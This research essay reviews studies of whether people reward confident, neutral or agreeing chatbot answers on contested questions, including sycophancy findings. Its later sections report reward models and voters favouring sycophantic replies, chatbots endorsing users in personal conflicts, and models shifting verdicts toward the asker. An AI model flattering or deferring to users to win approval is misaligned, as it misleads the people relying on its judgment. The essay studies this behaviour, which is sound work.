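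In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 179 people answers from OpenAI and Google models to exam or trivia questions and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. Each answer said that the model was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and came with a long explanation, a short one or none. Without an explanation, a typical answer was nine words long, and only the confidence phrase changed.

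People's belief in the answers rose at each step from "not sure" to "sure", for all three models. It also rose with the length of the explanation, although longer explanations didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The participants had little knowledge of their own. In the multiple-choice experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, and the model would have been right 39% of the time.

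It was reasonable for these people to believe an answer less when it expressed doubt, as long as the doubt was real. Steyvers and colleagues simulated a chatbot that sounds sure only when its internal confidence is high, by keeping only the cases in which its wording matched that confidence. In those cases, people were better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Hedging can therefore make an answer more useful but less believable, and a voter who rewards believability would still penalize it.

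Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people questions about little-known capital cities, each followed by only the opening words of a reply, such as "I'm certain it's" or "I think it's", without the answer itself. The participants decided whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer later. They relied on confident openings nearly 90% of the time, but chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time after hedged ones. They also relied on plain openings such as "The answer is" nearly 90% of the time, so hedging sharply reduced reliance, but expressing certainty did not noticeably raise it above the level for a plain statement.

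That agrees with the pattern in the quality ratings, where the cautious instruction lowered ratings far more than the assertive instruction raised them. If votes work the same way, a model would gain votes by leaving out hedges, but might not gain more by adding claims such as "I'm 100% certain". Zhou and colleagues also looked at data from people who chose between answers to train models, and concluded that those people were biased against expressions of uncertainty.

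The wording of the hedge also matters. In *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from an AI. First-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but...", made people less confident in the system and less likely to agree with it. They also made people's answers more accurate, apparently because fewer people accepted wrong advice. Impersonal hedges, such as "It's not clear, but...", had weaker effects that weren't statistically significant. Apparently, an AI can say that a matter is uncertain and keep most of its readers' trust, as long as it doesn't say that it is unsure itself.

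### A persuasion contest between people and models

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), Liu, Salvi and colleagues compared confident and hesitant styles in live conversation. Participants took a ten-question quiz and earned money for correct answers. During the quiz, some chatted with a persuader, either a person or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, who argued for a particular answer that was sometimes wrong. Human persuaders earned money when they succeeded. Quiz takers chose Claude's answer 67.5% of the time and the human persuader's answer 59.9% of the time. When the persuader argued for a wrong answer, the figures were 45.7% and 35.4%.

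The researchers then counted words in the chats. The human persuaders used hedging terms roughly 40% more often than Claude and DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model tested in a second study. The models also used words like "absolutely" and "completely" more often. The models may have won because they hedged less, but the word counts alone don't prove it.

The data don't support that conclusion, because quiz takers whose persuaders hedged more were no less likely to go along with them. The use of extreme words such as "absolutely" did predict success, and it statistically explained part of Claude's advantage. This evidence is only suggestive, because the researchers didn't randomly assign the persuaders' style or plan the word analysis in advance. Claude's side of a chat averaged 70 words and the human side 14, so the models also gave more reasons and more detail. DeepSeek used extreme words more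 than Claude did but was less persuasive, and had no significant advantage over the humans overall.

The word counts are also crude. The list of hedges includes "about", "should" and "would", which often express no doubt. The list of extreme words has only eight entries and leaves out "definitely", which Claude used repeatedly in the sample chats. Liu and colleagues warn that they counted words without looking at how the persuaders used them.

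The models' influence also declined over the quiz, mainly when they argued for wrong answers. Quiz takers' rate of going along with Claude fell from 72.6% to 60.5% after they had stayed at least 80% sure of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one. Sah and colleagues had likewise found that a human adviser's confidence loses its value once people catch the adviser in a mistake. This may affect a chatbot that people use every day more than an anonymous model that they judge once.

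### When admitting uncertainty helps

The strongest evidence against the view that people reward confidence comes from experiments in which uncertain advice did better. In *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, Gaertig and Simmons (2018) ran 11 studies in which 4,806 people received advice on forecasting an uncertain event. Advisers who said they were "not sure" got worse ratings than confident ones, as in earlier research. But people didn't mind when an adviser gave a range of outcomes, stated a probability, or called one result "more likely" than another. When choosing between two advisers, they more often chose the one who gave uncertain advice.

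That choice closely resembles a blind pairwise comparison, and the confident option lost. The result doesn't necessarily contradict Price and Stone's finding. Their students chose between two advisers who both estimated likelihoods, so neither adviser denied uncertainty. People may prefer bold estimates to timid ones and still distrust an adviser who claims to know the future.

Gaertig and Simmons (2023), in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice*, later tested whether people act on uncertain advice. In 12 studies with 17,615 participants, people made predictions, mostly about sports, and then saw a forecast that usually came from a statistical model. Everyone in a study saw the same best guess, such as a combined score of 45 points in a football game, and a random half also read that there was a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60. In 11 of the 12 studies, people followed the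 advice more when it included a range, although the difference wasn't always statistically significant. Gaertig and Simmons suggest that an adviser who claims to know exactly what will happen isn't very credible, and that a range also shows people when their own guess is far off.

Chatbots often hedge with phrases like "it probably depends on a lot of factors", which give readers almost no information compared with the range of 30 to 60 points. Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* notes one exception in the 2018 studies: people didn't like it when advisers who otherwise seemed confident added a "probably". A chatbot that adds "probably" to an otherwise firm answer may therefore put users off, which it could avoid by saying what the uncertainty is.

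The same distinction applies to contested questions. A chatbot could say "I'm not sure whether executions deter murder" or "Researchers disagree about whether executions deter murder". Both sentences express uncertainty, but only the first makes the chatbot seem poorly informed. If the findings on advice apply here too, voters would mark down only the first, which would help balanced answers that are firmly worded.

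People also differ in their taste for confidence. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that reflective thinkers saw moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, except when the situation left little room for doubt. In one of Price and Stone's experiments, by contrast, people who enjoy thinking hard were more drawn to the overconfident adviser. It is therefore hard to guess whether people who visit Arena to compare chatbots would be more or less drawn to a confident tone than the general public.

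## The case that people prefer neutral answers to contested questions

Unlike most participants in the experiments on confidence, someone who asks a chatbot about the death penalty often already has a view. They may still lack a fair account of the dispute, including arguments that their own side rarely mentions. Those who think users prefer neutrality believe that people want such an account from a chatbot, and that it loses their trust when it takes sides.

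### A source both sides can trust

Stray and colleagues draw their idea of neutrality partly from research on mediation. They think a chatbot should stay neutral for the same reason a mediator does, to keep the trust of both sides. They would rather have one source of information that everyone trusts than several rival sources, each trusted by one camp. They accept that there are good arguments for chatbots that campaign for a cause, as long as some widely used ones don't.

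This explains why neutral chatbots might be good for a country, but not why an individual would prefer one. The history of American news, as Hall tells it in *AI's Political Architecture*, offers some evidence for both sides, because audiences have supported both partisan and neutral news. In 1870, almost 90% of the urban daily newspapers that covered politics advertised a connection to a party. In the 20th century, newspapers began to compete on neutral facts as well as ideology, and for decades neutrality dominated important parts of the news. Cable television, talk radio and the internet then helped to bring partisan news back.

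Another reason for doubt is what psychologists call the hostile media effect. People with strong views tend to see even-handed news coverage as biased against their side. If the effect applied fully to chatbots, a balanced answer would annoy people on both sides.

Suspected bias makes people trust a chatbot less. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans chat with ChatGPT about an economic belief that they held and most academic economists reject, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. Before the chat, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward the other party's sources. The strongest version of this warning included a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

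Participants who read no warning moved 1.20 points away from the misconception on a scale from 0 to 4. Those who read the strongest warning moved 0.86 points, or 28% less. They also trusted AI slightly less afterwards and were less willing to let it challenge their opinions again. A warning that ChatGPT had biases in no particular direction had a significantly smaller effect than the partisan warnings.

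People therefore react badly to a chatbot that they think favors the other party. No group read that ChatGPT favored their own party, so the experiment doesn't show whether people dislike bias in general or only bias against them. The warning was also about the chatbot itself, but voters in a blind test don't know which chatbot wrote each answer, so they can detect bias only in the wording.

### Slant and quality

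Westwood, Grimmer and Hall studied how Americans react to the wording of chatbot answers. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies. According to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, they showed people the answers anonymously and in pairs. The 10,007 respondents made 180,126 assessments, or about 18 each. Respondents compared the political slant of the two answers and rated quality separately.

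Harrison reports that respondents saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a stronger slant than Democrats did, but Democrats also saw a left-leaning slant in the models from seven of the eight companies.

Hall then compared quality ratings for answers with a perceived Democratic slant, a perceived Republican slant and no perceived slant. Each party's supporters rated answers slanted toward their party higher than other people did. But Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave much higher ratings to answers without a perceived slant. Hall concludes in *AI's Political Architecture* that Americans "on net" seem to want neutral answers to contentious questions rather than a chatbot that echoes their views.

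The same people judged both slant and quality, so one judgment may have influenced the other. Suppose a Democrat reads a mild argument for abolishing the death penalty. It may seem like common sense to her, so she rates it as unslanted and good. She then rates an equally mild argument for keeping the death penalty as slanted and poor. Her ratings would suggest a preference for neutrality even if she was rewarding only agreement.

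Stray and colleagues have evidence that people do judge this way. Their participants considered one-sided answers that favored their own position at least as fair as balanced ones. This can't fully explain Hall's result, though, because many Democrats noticed a left-wing slant in answers they presumably agreed with.

In another experiment, which depends less on people's judgments of slant, the researchers told the models to be neutral and showed people the new answers. These answers contained more words like "complex" and "sides", and people considered them less biased and better. Harrison adds that people were more likely to trust neutrally worded answers and to consider using the model that wrote them.

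Republicans in particular became modestly more interested in using the models. This could mean that people like neutrality or that they like agreement, because most models leaned left to begin with and a more neutral answer was closer to what Republicans believe. A similar rise among Democrats would be better evidence that people like neutrality, because it moves answers away from Democrats' own views. The instruction also changed the tone of answers as well as the side they took, since phrases like "careful consideration" make an answer sound more cautious.

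### Approval from both sides

Stray and colleagues addressed the problem of perceived slant by deciding in advance which answers would be one-sided and asking participants for their own positions. They collected 200 questions, almost all from Reddit posts, with ten for each of 20 issues. Some were neutral, such as "Do you agree or disagree with the death penalty?", and others were loaded, such as "Why isn't affirmative action racist?"

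Each question received eight answers, for a total of 1,600. Five were ordinary replies from Meta's Llama Maverick, xAI's Grok 4.1, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 also wrote the two one-sided answers and the balanced one, which combined shorter versions of the other two. The balanced answer gave both sides equal space, and each side came first half the time. The researchers asked for about 150 words and removed bold type and other formatting, so length and layout can't explain much of the difference between the answers.

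The 7,434 participants, all from the United States, stated their positions on four randomly chosen issues and read one answer on each. They didn't know which model had written each answer or what instructions the model had received. They rated each answer on its own instead of choosing between two, so the study was blind but not a pairwise comparison.

Participants rated how much they agreed with seven statements, such as "I approve of this AI response". The researchers converted the ratings into scores from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means "neither agree nor disagree" and 0.75 means "agree". The table gives the average approval scores for the three kinds of answer that GPT-5.4 was instructed to write.

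| Answer | Readers on the conservative side | Readers on the liberal side | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argues for the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Argues for the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.685 |

Readers scored answers on their own side highest, but only 0.06 above balanced answers. Answers on the opposing side scored 0.21 below balanced ones. Any hostile media effect was too weak to make balanced answers unpopular with either side.

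The researchers define a neutral answer by how much each of the two sides approves of it. They first discard any answer if another one pleases one side more without pleasing the other side less. The remaining answers form what economists call the Pareto frontier, and the researchers choose the one with the smallest gap in approval. A refusal might have no slant and still not qualify as neutral, because both sides would probably prefer a real answer.

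Balanced answers came out best by this definition on 12 of the 20 issues, and no other kind did so on more than three. The method can only identify the best of the eight kinds the researchers tried, so a better balanced answer may exist.

### When an opinion would win

The table's last column is for an evenly split audience. A chatbot that always argued for the same side would average 0.61, and a balanced chatbot would average 0.685. A chatbot that always agreed with the reader would average about 0.745, but this would require knowing the reader's side.

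It wouldn't have to be right every time. If p is the share of readers whose side it guesses correctly, its average approval is

0.745p + 0.475(1 − p)

This is greater than 0.685 only if p is more than 0.21/0.27, or about 78%. Similarly, a chatbot that gives everyone the same opinion would do better than a balanced one only if more than about 78% of its readers shared that opinion. A general-purpose chatbot is unlikely to have such an audience on the issues in this study, but a partisan website might. A chatbot that remembers a user's earlier conversations might also predict that user's politics accurately enough to pass the threshold.

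Votes could favor opinionated answers more than these ratings do. In the earlier example of 60 voters who would keep the death penalty and 40 who would abolish it, the majority's opinion beat a balanced answer by 60 votes to 40. But based on this study's average scores, the same 100 people would rate the balanced answer higher, at 0.68 to the conservative answer's 0.64.

Real readers wouldn't vote so uniformly. Suppose individual scores vary around the averages with a standard deviation of 0.3, a reader's scores for the two answers are independent, and each reader picks the answer with the higher score. Conservatives would choose the conservative answer about 56% of the time, and liberals would choose the balanced answer about 69% of the time. The balanced answer would win about 54% of the votes.

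The result depends on the assumed standard deviation and the assumption of independence. Nobody in the study rated two answers to the same question, so the data don't show how consistently people would pick the answer that favors their own side. The study is therefore good evidence that people on both sides approve of balanced answers, but weaker evidence that those answers would win on a site like Arena.

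The results also may not apply to milder opinions. The researchers told GPT-5.4 to state each side's arguments "directly as facts", in a declarative tone and without disclaimers, so the balanced answers were compared with emphatic advocacy. A calm opinion that acknowledged the other side's best argument might have lost less approval among opponents, and the threshold would then be lower than 78%.

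Participants were also judging replies to a stranger's question. Someone who asks "Why isn't affirmative action racist?" in earnest may be less patient with a balanced reply than someone who is paid to read one. Even in the study, answers to loaded questions received lower approval than answers to neutral questions.

### Where balance costs most

On average, each side's approval was less than 10% lower for the balanced answer than for the one that took its side, but the gap was larger on some issues. It was 26% for conservatives on abortion and 14% for liberals on moving money from the police to social services. Stray and colleagues attribute these gaps to readers who objected to including the other side at all. One participant wrote about a balanced answer on school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin".

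Someone who believes abortion is the killing of a child may feel about a balanced answer on it roughly as most people would feel about a balanced answer on slavery. OpenAI's rules make an exception for slavery because hardly anyone now defends it. OpenAI can't make one for abortion without taking a side in a dispute that divides the country. A developer who wants to please both sides therefore has to accept that some readers will find a balanced answer insulting.

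Few readers in this study complained of false balance. When the researchers averaged each participant's responses to the seven statements, balanced answers scored 0.25 or less in only 4% of cases, compared with 14% for one-sided answers and 7% for the models' ordinary answers. About a tenth of the people who gave balanced answers these low scores complained of false balance, or roughly one in 250 of all readers.

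Some satisfied readers also valued opinions. Among people who gave an answer a high score, 26% of those who had read a one-sided answer praised it for taking a reasoned position, compared with 9% of those who had read a balanced answer. One person liked a Grok reply on gun control because it answered immediately and didn't "sugar-coat it". Satisfied readers of balanced answers more often praised them for being impartial even when the answer disagreed with the reader, which 40% mentioned. They praised clarity and brevity less often, perhaps because it is hard to fit two sides into 150 words.

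The models' ordinary replies show why an even score isn't enough. Conservatives and liberals differed most on GPT-5.4's replies, scoring them 0.60 and 0.72, and least on Grok's, scoring them 0.60 and 0.61. By that measure, Grok was the most neutral of the five models.

But Grok's replies reached the Pareto frontier on only one issue in 20. On the rest, some other answer would have pleased one side more without pleasing the other less. Liberals and conservatives liked Grok's replies about equally on average, but this varied a good deal by issue. Liberals liked them more on abortion and a universal basic income, and conservatives liked them more on deportation and transgender athletes.

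A chatbot that leans left on half the issues and right on the other half can be neutral on average without giving a single neutral answer. Grok's overall approval was about 0.605, almost the same as that of a fixed opinion shown to a divided audience. Claude's replies averaged 0.67 across the two sides, nearly as high as the balanced answers. Taking sides may be part of the reason for Grok's lower approval, but Grok may also have written less well than the other models, and the comparison doesn't separate these explanations.

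### What people say they want

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a project at OpenAI, provides evidence from outside the United States. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four chatbot answers to each of up to 20 prompts. They then rated possible features of an answer from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could add their own.

One prompt was "would universal basic income help the us economy?" On average, people gave a positive rating to presenting arguments for and against, so that users could reach their own conclusion, and a negative rating to taking "a clear, one‑sided stance". One suggestion was to stay neutral unless there was overwhelming evidence either way. That exception is sensible because the effect of a basic income on the economy is partly a question of fact.

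OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an earlier analysis of the rankings. The company had a model rank the same answers by OpenAI's Model Spec, and people agreed with that model about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on the rules about objectivity. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Some of these disagreements may have been about what a chatbot should be willing to write, rather than whether it should take sides.

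People who sincerely ask for neutrality may also exempt whatever they regard as settled. In another prompt, a parent wanted help talking to a child "about our beliefs on being gay". Hitzig and colleagues reduced the participants' wishes to four highly rated features that they considered compatible. One was a neutral tone that avoided personal opinions, and another was affirming that same-sex relationships are as morally and socially legitimate as heterosexual ones. Many religious parents would regard that affirmation as taking a side.

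These are statements about what an answer should contain, and the PRISM study found only a weak link between what people said they wanted and the reasons they gave for their choices. The statements do have some predictive value, since when Hitzig and colleagues scored new answers against the participants' wishes, the higher-scoring answer won a little over 60% of comparisons. But the scores combined every feature, including evidence, tone and practical advice, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of neutrality alone.

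### Neutral people and neutral chatbots

Research on how people judge one another suggests the opposite. *Staying neutral can hurt your reputation, study finds* (Kelly, 2026) describes 11 studies in North America in which people were skeptical of those who claimed to be neutral on controversial issues. Gabrielle Adams, one of the researchers, said that people consider someone neutral "basically as immoral as someone who holds an opposing viewpoint". *When and Why “Staying out of It” Backfires* (Silver and Shaw, 2022) examined the same problem in moral and political disagreements.

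In the study by Stray and colleagues, balanced answers scored 0.21 higher than opposing ones. If people judged chatbots as they judge people who stay out of a dispute, the two kinds of answer should have scored about equally badly. One possible reason for the difference is that people assume a friend or colleague is hiding a view on abortion, but don't assume this of a chatbot. Another is that a balanced answer gives the reader two sets of arguments, while a person who stays out of a dispute may contribute nothing.

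Wording may matter too, because a chatbot can describe a debate without talking about itself. *HUMT DUMT* (Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky, 2025) measures how human chatbot answers sound. It uses GPT-2, an older language model, to compare how likely the text is to follow "he said" or "she said" with how likely it is to follow "it said". Greetings score high and computer code scores low. Across five datasets of human preferences, including Arena votes and the PRISM ratings, the preferred answers sounded less human on average.

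The difference was largest in PRISM, at about 4%. Since many PRISM conversations are about contested values, Cheng and colleagues suggest that on such topics people especially prefer a less human tone to a chatbot that asserts an opinion. They also trained a model to sound less human and had people compare its answers with the original model's. On PRISM prompts, people preferred the less human version 44% of the time and the original 35%. Across all prompts, the figures were 40% and 36%, and the difference was not statistically significant.

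This supports a preference for neutrality only indirectly, because the measure doesn't record whether an answer takes a side. In one of the paper's examples, a person asked whether trans women should compete in women's sports. Claude 2.1 began, "I do not have a definitive view on this complex issue," while a model from the company Cohere began by describing the debate. Both openings were neutral, and the person preferred Cohere's. If that choice is typical, some of the preference in PRISM is for neutral answers in which the chatbot doesn't mention itself. Similarly, Kim and colleagues found that "I'm not sure" reduced trust in an AI more than "It's not clear" did.

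## The case that people reward agreement with themselves

Someone who praises a chatbot for its straight answer on abortion may like straight answers, or may just like hearing their own opinion. If users are mostly rewarding agreement, an opinionated answer should win when it matches the user's view and lose when it doesn't.

Neither of the other readings predicts that reversal. Suppose an emphatic opinion on the death penalty competes with a softly worded balanced answer, and a researcher counts supporters' and opponents' votes separately.

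| What people reward | Emphatic opinion's win rate among voters who share it | Its win rate among voters who oppose it |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Above 50% | Above 50% |
| Neutrality | Below 50% | Below 50% |
| Agreement | Above 50% | Below 50% |

The ratings that Stray and colleagues collected fit the last row, although people scored their own side's answers only slightly above balanced ones. Most other evidence comes from research on sycophancy, where the user has usually made a claim or described a personal conflict.

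### Features that predict people's choices

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, studied 15,000 pairs of answers from a dataset that Anthropic had collected to train its models. In each pair, a paid worker had chosen the more helpful answer. The researchers had GPT-4 compare the two answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness, politeness and agreement with the user's beliefs. They then fitted a formula much like the one for style control, but without scores for the models:

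log-odds that A wins = α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃

Each φ is 1 if answer A has more of a feature, −1 if B has more and 0 if they are equal. Each α estimates how much the corresponding feature matters when the others are equal. The formula correctly predicted 71.3% of choices in pairs held back for testing, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data.

No feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points, enough to turn an even contest into a 56% win rate. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features. Truthfulness also helped. When Sharma and colleagues varied the data or left out a feature, being "authoritative" sometimes mattered more than matching the user. They had told GPT-4 that authoritative answers are confident, commanding or forceful and may lack nuance, which is close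 to what assertiveness means here.

These results support both the idea that people reward confidence and the idea that they reward agreement. They can't show whether a forceful answer wins only when it agrees with the user, because the formula adds the two effects together. Testing that would require an extra term for answers that are forceful and also agree with the user.

The agreement feature is also broad. It includes cases such as giving a vegetarian recipe to a user who asked for one, which isn't sycophancy. Some of the effect may just be a reward for doing what the user asked.

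Sharma and colleagues also collected 266 misconceptions and prepared three replies to each: a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a persuasive, sycophantic reply that agreed with the misconception. The reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 scored the sycophantic reply above the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction above the sycophantic reply, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic reply higher 45% of the time.

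The 95% figure overstates the appeal of agreement, because the bare corrections gave no details and the researchers picked each sycophantic reply as the best of 4,096 attempts. In the fairer comparison, with explained corrections, five paid workers judged each pair. They also usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

These workers were judging replies to someone else's mistake, and they couldn't look anything up. A worker who chose the sycophantic reply may have found it convincing without having any prior opinion on the question. The experiment shows that well-written falsehoods can win votes from people who can't check them, which supports the confidence reading as much as the agreement reading.

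### Agreement in blind votes

On Arena, the voter is usually the person who wrote the prompt, so an answer that agrees with the user also agrees with the voter. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), most of them at Meta, used this overlap to test on real votes whether people reward agreement with themselves. They sampled up to 50,000 examples from each of three datasets and kept those in which the user made a claim. A language model then rated each answer on a seven-step scale from strongly challenging the claim to explicitly endorsing it. On a set of nearly 300 answers, the model's judgments of whether agreement was inappropriate matched the human majority 92% of the time.

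| Dataset | Who chose | Preferred answer was more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to the site | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| HH-RLHF | Paid workers imagining that they wrote the request | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Community Alignment | Participants in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

The more agreeable answer won about 54% of the time on Arena, 55% in HH-RLHF and 51% in Community Alignment, counting a pair of equally agreeable answers as half a win for each. Sharma and colleagues also drew their pairs from HH-RLHF, so two quite different methods found a similarly modest effect in the same dataset.

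Results vary widely around this average, depending on the kind of claim. On contested moral and interpersonal claims, which most resemble the death penalty question, Arena voters preferred the more agreeable answer 19.6 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. The difference was 14.7 points in HH-RLHF and only 3.3 in Community Alignment. By the same half-win calculation, the more agreeable answer on Arena won about 60% of the time, equal to a gap of roughly 69 points on Arena's scale. On moral claims that the grader considered plainly wrong, Arena voters favored the more agreeable answer by even more, 23.4 points, while the people in Community Alignment slightly favored the less agreeable one.

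Bhattacharjee and colleagues think the setting may explain the contrast, because Arena visitors may pick whatever they personally like, while participants in a project about diverse values may judge more carefully. They also found a stronger preference for agreeable answers when users showed little openness to disagreement. Both findings fit the view that people reward agreement with themselves, but they limit it to certain voters and questions.

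Even the 60% doesn't show that people prefer agreement to balance. Neutral answers are in the middle of the seven-step scale, so a vote for a neutral answer over a challenging one counts as a win for the more agreeable answer. Someone who wants balance would cast that vote too. A soft challenge also counts as more agreeable than a strong one, although both disagree with the user. Different models usually wrote the two Arena answers, so the more agreeable one may have been better in other ways.

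### Advice on personal conflicts

Experimenters can avoid that last problem by deciding in advance which replies will agree. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues did this in three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a conflict adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Forum users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had taken the poster's side. Participants read a reply that either endorsed the behavior or sided with the forum. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that was set up either to endorse what they had done or to disapprove of it.

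Participants rated the endorsing replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, a difference of between about half a point and a little under one point on a seven-point scale. They also trusted the endorsing chatbot more and, in the two experiments with a reported figure, were 13% more inclined to return to it.

People preferred replies that took their side, and warmth doesn't explain the preference. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues also varied whether the reply sounded friendly and human or neutral and machine-like, and this had no significant effect on quality ratings or on people's willingness to return.

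People also mistook agreement for impartiality, much as Stray and colleagues' participants did. They often described the sycophantic chatbots as "objective," "fair" or "honest." A person who tells a pollster they want a fair chatbot might therefore vote for one that takes their side, believing it to be fair.

The experiments compared endorsement only with disapproval. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral version because people often read "neutral" replies as tacit approval of what they had done. That makes sense for personal advice, where a friend who hears the story and raises no objection seems to be on your side. People are less likely to read a balanced answer on the death penalty as approval, because it includes the opposing case. Each participant also saw only one kind of reply, so the results are ratings rather than choices between two answers.

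### Liking an answer and learning from it

Hall and Hart (a different Hall from the author of *AI's Political Architecture*) also included an ordinary chatbot in their study, published in *Computers in Human Behavior* in October 2026. As Lee (2026) explains in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, 438 participants each chose a relationship problem they cared about and discussed it with one of three chatbots. One validated their thinking, one challenged it, and the third was a popular chatbot with its default settings.

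People who talked to the validating chatbot found it more appealing, enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again. But people who talked to the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more. They also wrote longer replies and explained their thinking in more depth, which Hall and Hart took as a sign of greater mental effort.

The default chatbot affected enjoyment and mental effort in much the same way as the validating one. Hall and Hart lean toward the view that people's wish for validation has shaped chatbots. Lee connects this to training on user approval, citing OpenAI's account of the overly flattering GPT-4o update that the company withdrew in 2025. The experiment doesn't test how the default chatbot came to behave as it did.

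"Learned more" means that participants felt they had learned more, not necessarily that they would do better on a test. Long replies may also be a sign of defensiveness, since people whose views have just been challenged have more to answer. Still, participants felt that the challenging chatbot had taught them something, and they liked it less anyway. A vote for the better answer could reflect either reaction, depending on what the voter takes "better" to mean. If most voters take it to mean "more pleasant", the results may mislead a developer who wants useful chatbots.

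A University of Michigan study gives a reason to doubt that challenging people changes their minds. Gadget published the university's account of it as *What happens when AI disagrees with you?* (2026). Atakan Atamer and colleagues gave each of 482 American adults one of three dilemmas: a conflict between a partner and family, whether to forgive a partner who cheated, or whether to tell a group of friends about a differing preference. Participants made a choice and rated how strongly they believed in it. An AI then either agreed with their reasoning or challenged it.

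Agreement from the AI made people more confident in their choice, but disagreement didn't make them significantly less confident. People it disagreed with were more likely to find it "machine-like" and worse at understanding emotions, and were less interested in using AI for similar conversations. Atamer said that people "may simply discount the AI's response". None of the dilemmas had an objectively right answer, so people who kept their choice weren't necessarily being stubborn.

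Gadget describes the study as being about "social issues", but all three dilemmas were private. People might react differently to disagreement about gun control, where they have probably heard the other side many times. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* describes experiments that come closer to politics. In the first, participants gave their views on gun control before and after talking to a chatbot that was sycophantic, disagreeable, given no special instructions, or limited to discussing cats and dogs. The third experiment separated chatbots that offered facts from those that merely validated or disagreed. This distinction is useful because a user may like an agreeing answer for the new arguments it supplies. As the headline indicates, though, the research was mainly about how chatbots affect people's opinion of themselves, rather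 than which answer they would vote for.

### Engaging with a view without deferring to it

An answer can take a user's view seriously without adopting it. Psychologists call this receptiveness, which means using language that signals a willingness to think about an opposing view. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a user who likes a poem that the chatbot would otherwise judge bad. The table paraphrases the paper's examples.

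| | Judgment stays the same | Judgment shifts to match the user |
|---|---|---|
| Receptive | I see why you like it, but I think it has serious flaws. | I see why you like it, and I think it's excellent too. |
| Dismissive | It's a bad poem, and you're wrong to like it. | I like it. |

Only the replies in the right-hand column show deference. But both receptive replies begin with the same reassuring words, so a researcher who checks replies for validation could wrongly count the top-left one as sycophantic. Isley and colleagues found this error in common measures of sycophancy. They had a model rewrite Reddit comments to be more receptive while still telling the person they were in the wrong, and the comments' sycophancy scores rose.

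They then tested which version people prefer, in something close to a blind pairwise comparison. Each of 200 participants read five conflicts, said whether the person asking was in the wrong, and then saw two replies side by side, an original and a more receptive rewrite. Both replies told the asker that they were in the wrong, and the rewrites averaged almost the same length as the originals. Half of the originals came from people on Reddit and half from AI models.

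Participants rated the receptive versions of the human comments 1.5 points higher than the originals on a seven-point scale. For the models' replies, the difference was only 0.13 points, probably because the originals were already fairly receptive. Participants also thought the asker would be more likely to listen to the receptive version, and said they would rather take their own problems to its author.

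In 62% of cases, participants thought the asker was in the wrong. They still preferred the receptive versions of the human comments, by 1.66 points, so they weren't just siding with the asker. People can therefore like an agreeable tone without wanting the answer to take the asker's side. This preference for tone may explain some of the agreement effect on Arena, where a gentle challenge that beats a harsh one counts as a win for the more agreeable answer. It can't explain all of the results from Cheng and colleagues, because the replies in that study differed in their verdicts.

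Receptive language usually includes some hedging, points of agreement and an acknowledgment of the other view, so the preferred replies probably sounded less certain. If so, this is evidence against the idea that voters always reward confidence. However, the rewriting changed several things at once and may have made the comments more fluent, so the hedging may have had no effect on people's preference.

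Chatbots that try to be receptive can end up deferring to the user. To measure this, Isley and colleagues described the same conflict to a model twice, once from the asker's perspective and once from a neutral third person's. A case scores 1 if the model blames the asker more in the neutral version, 0 if it blames the asker less, and 0.5 if the verdict is the same. An average above 0.5 means that the model favors whoever is asking. When the researchers told the models to be more receptive, Claude Sonnet 5's average rose from 0.47 to 0.56 and Gemini 3.7 Flash's rose from 0.49 to 0.54. When the models instead wrote a reply first and then revised its wording without changing the judgment, the averages stayed close to where they started, at 0.48 and 0.50.

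### What a test needs to know about its voters

Suppose a share s of voters agree with an opinionated answer. It beats a balanced answer with win rate a among those voters and b among everyone else. Its overall win rate is

W = s × a + (1 − s) × b

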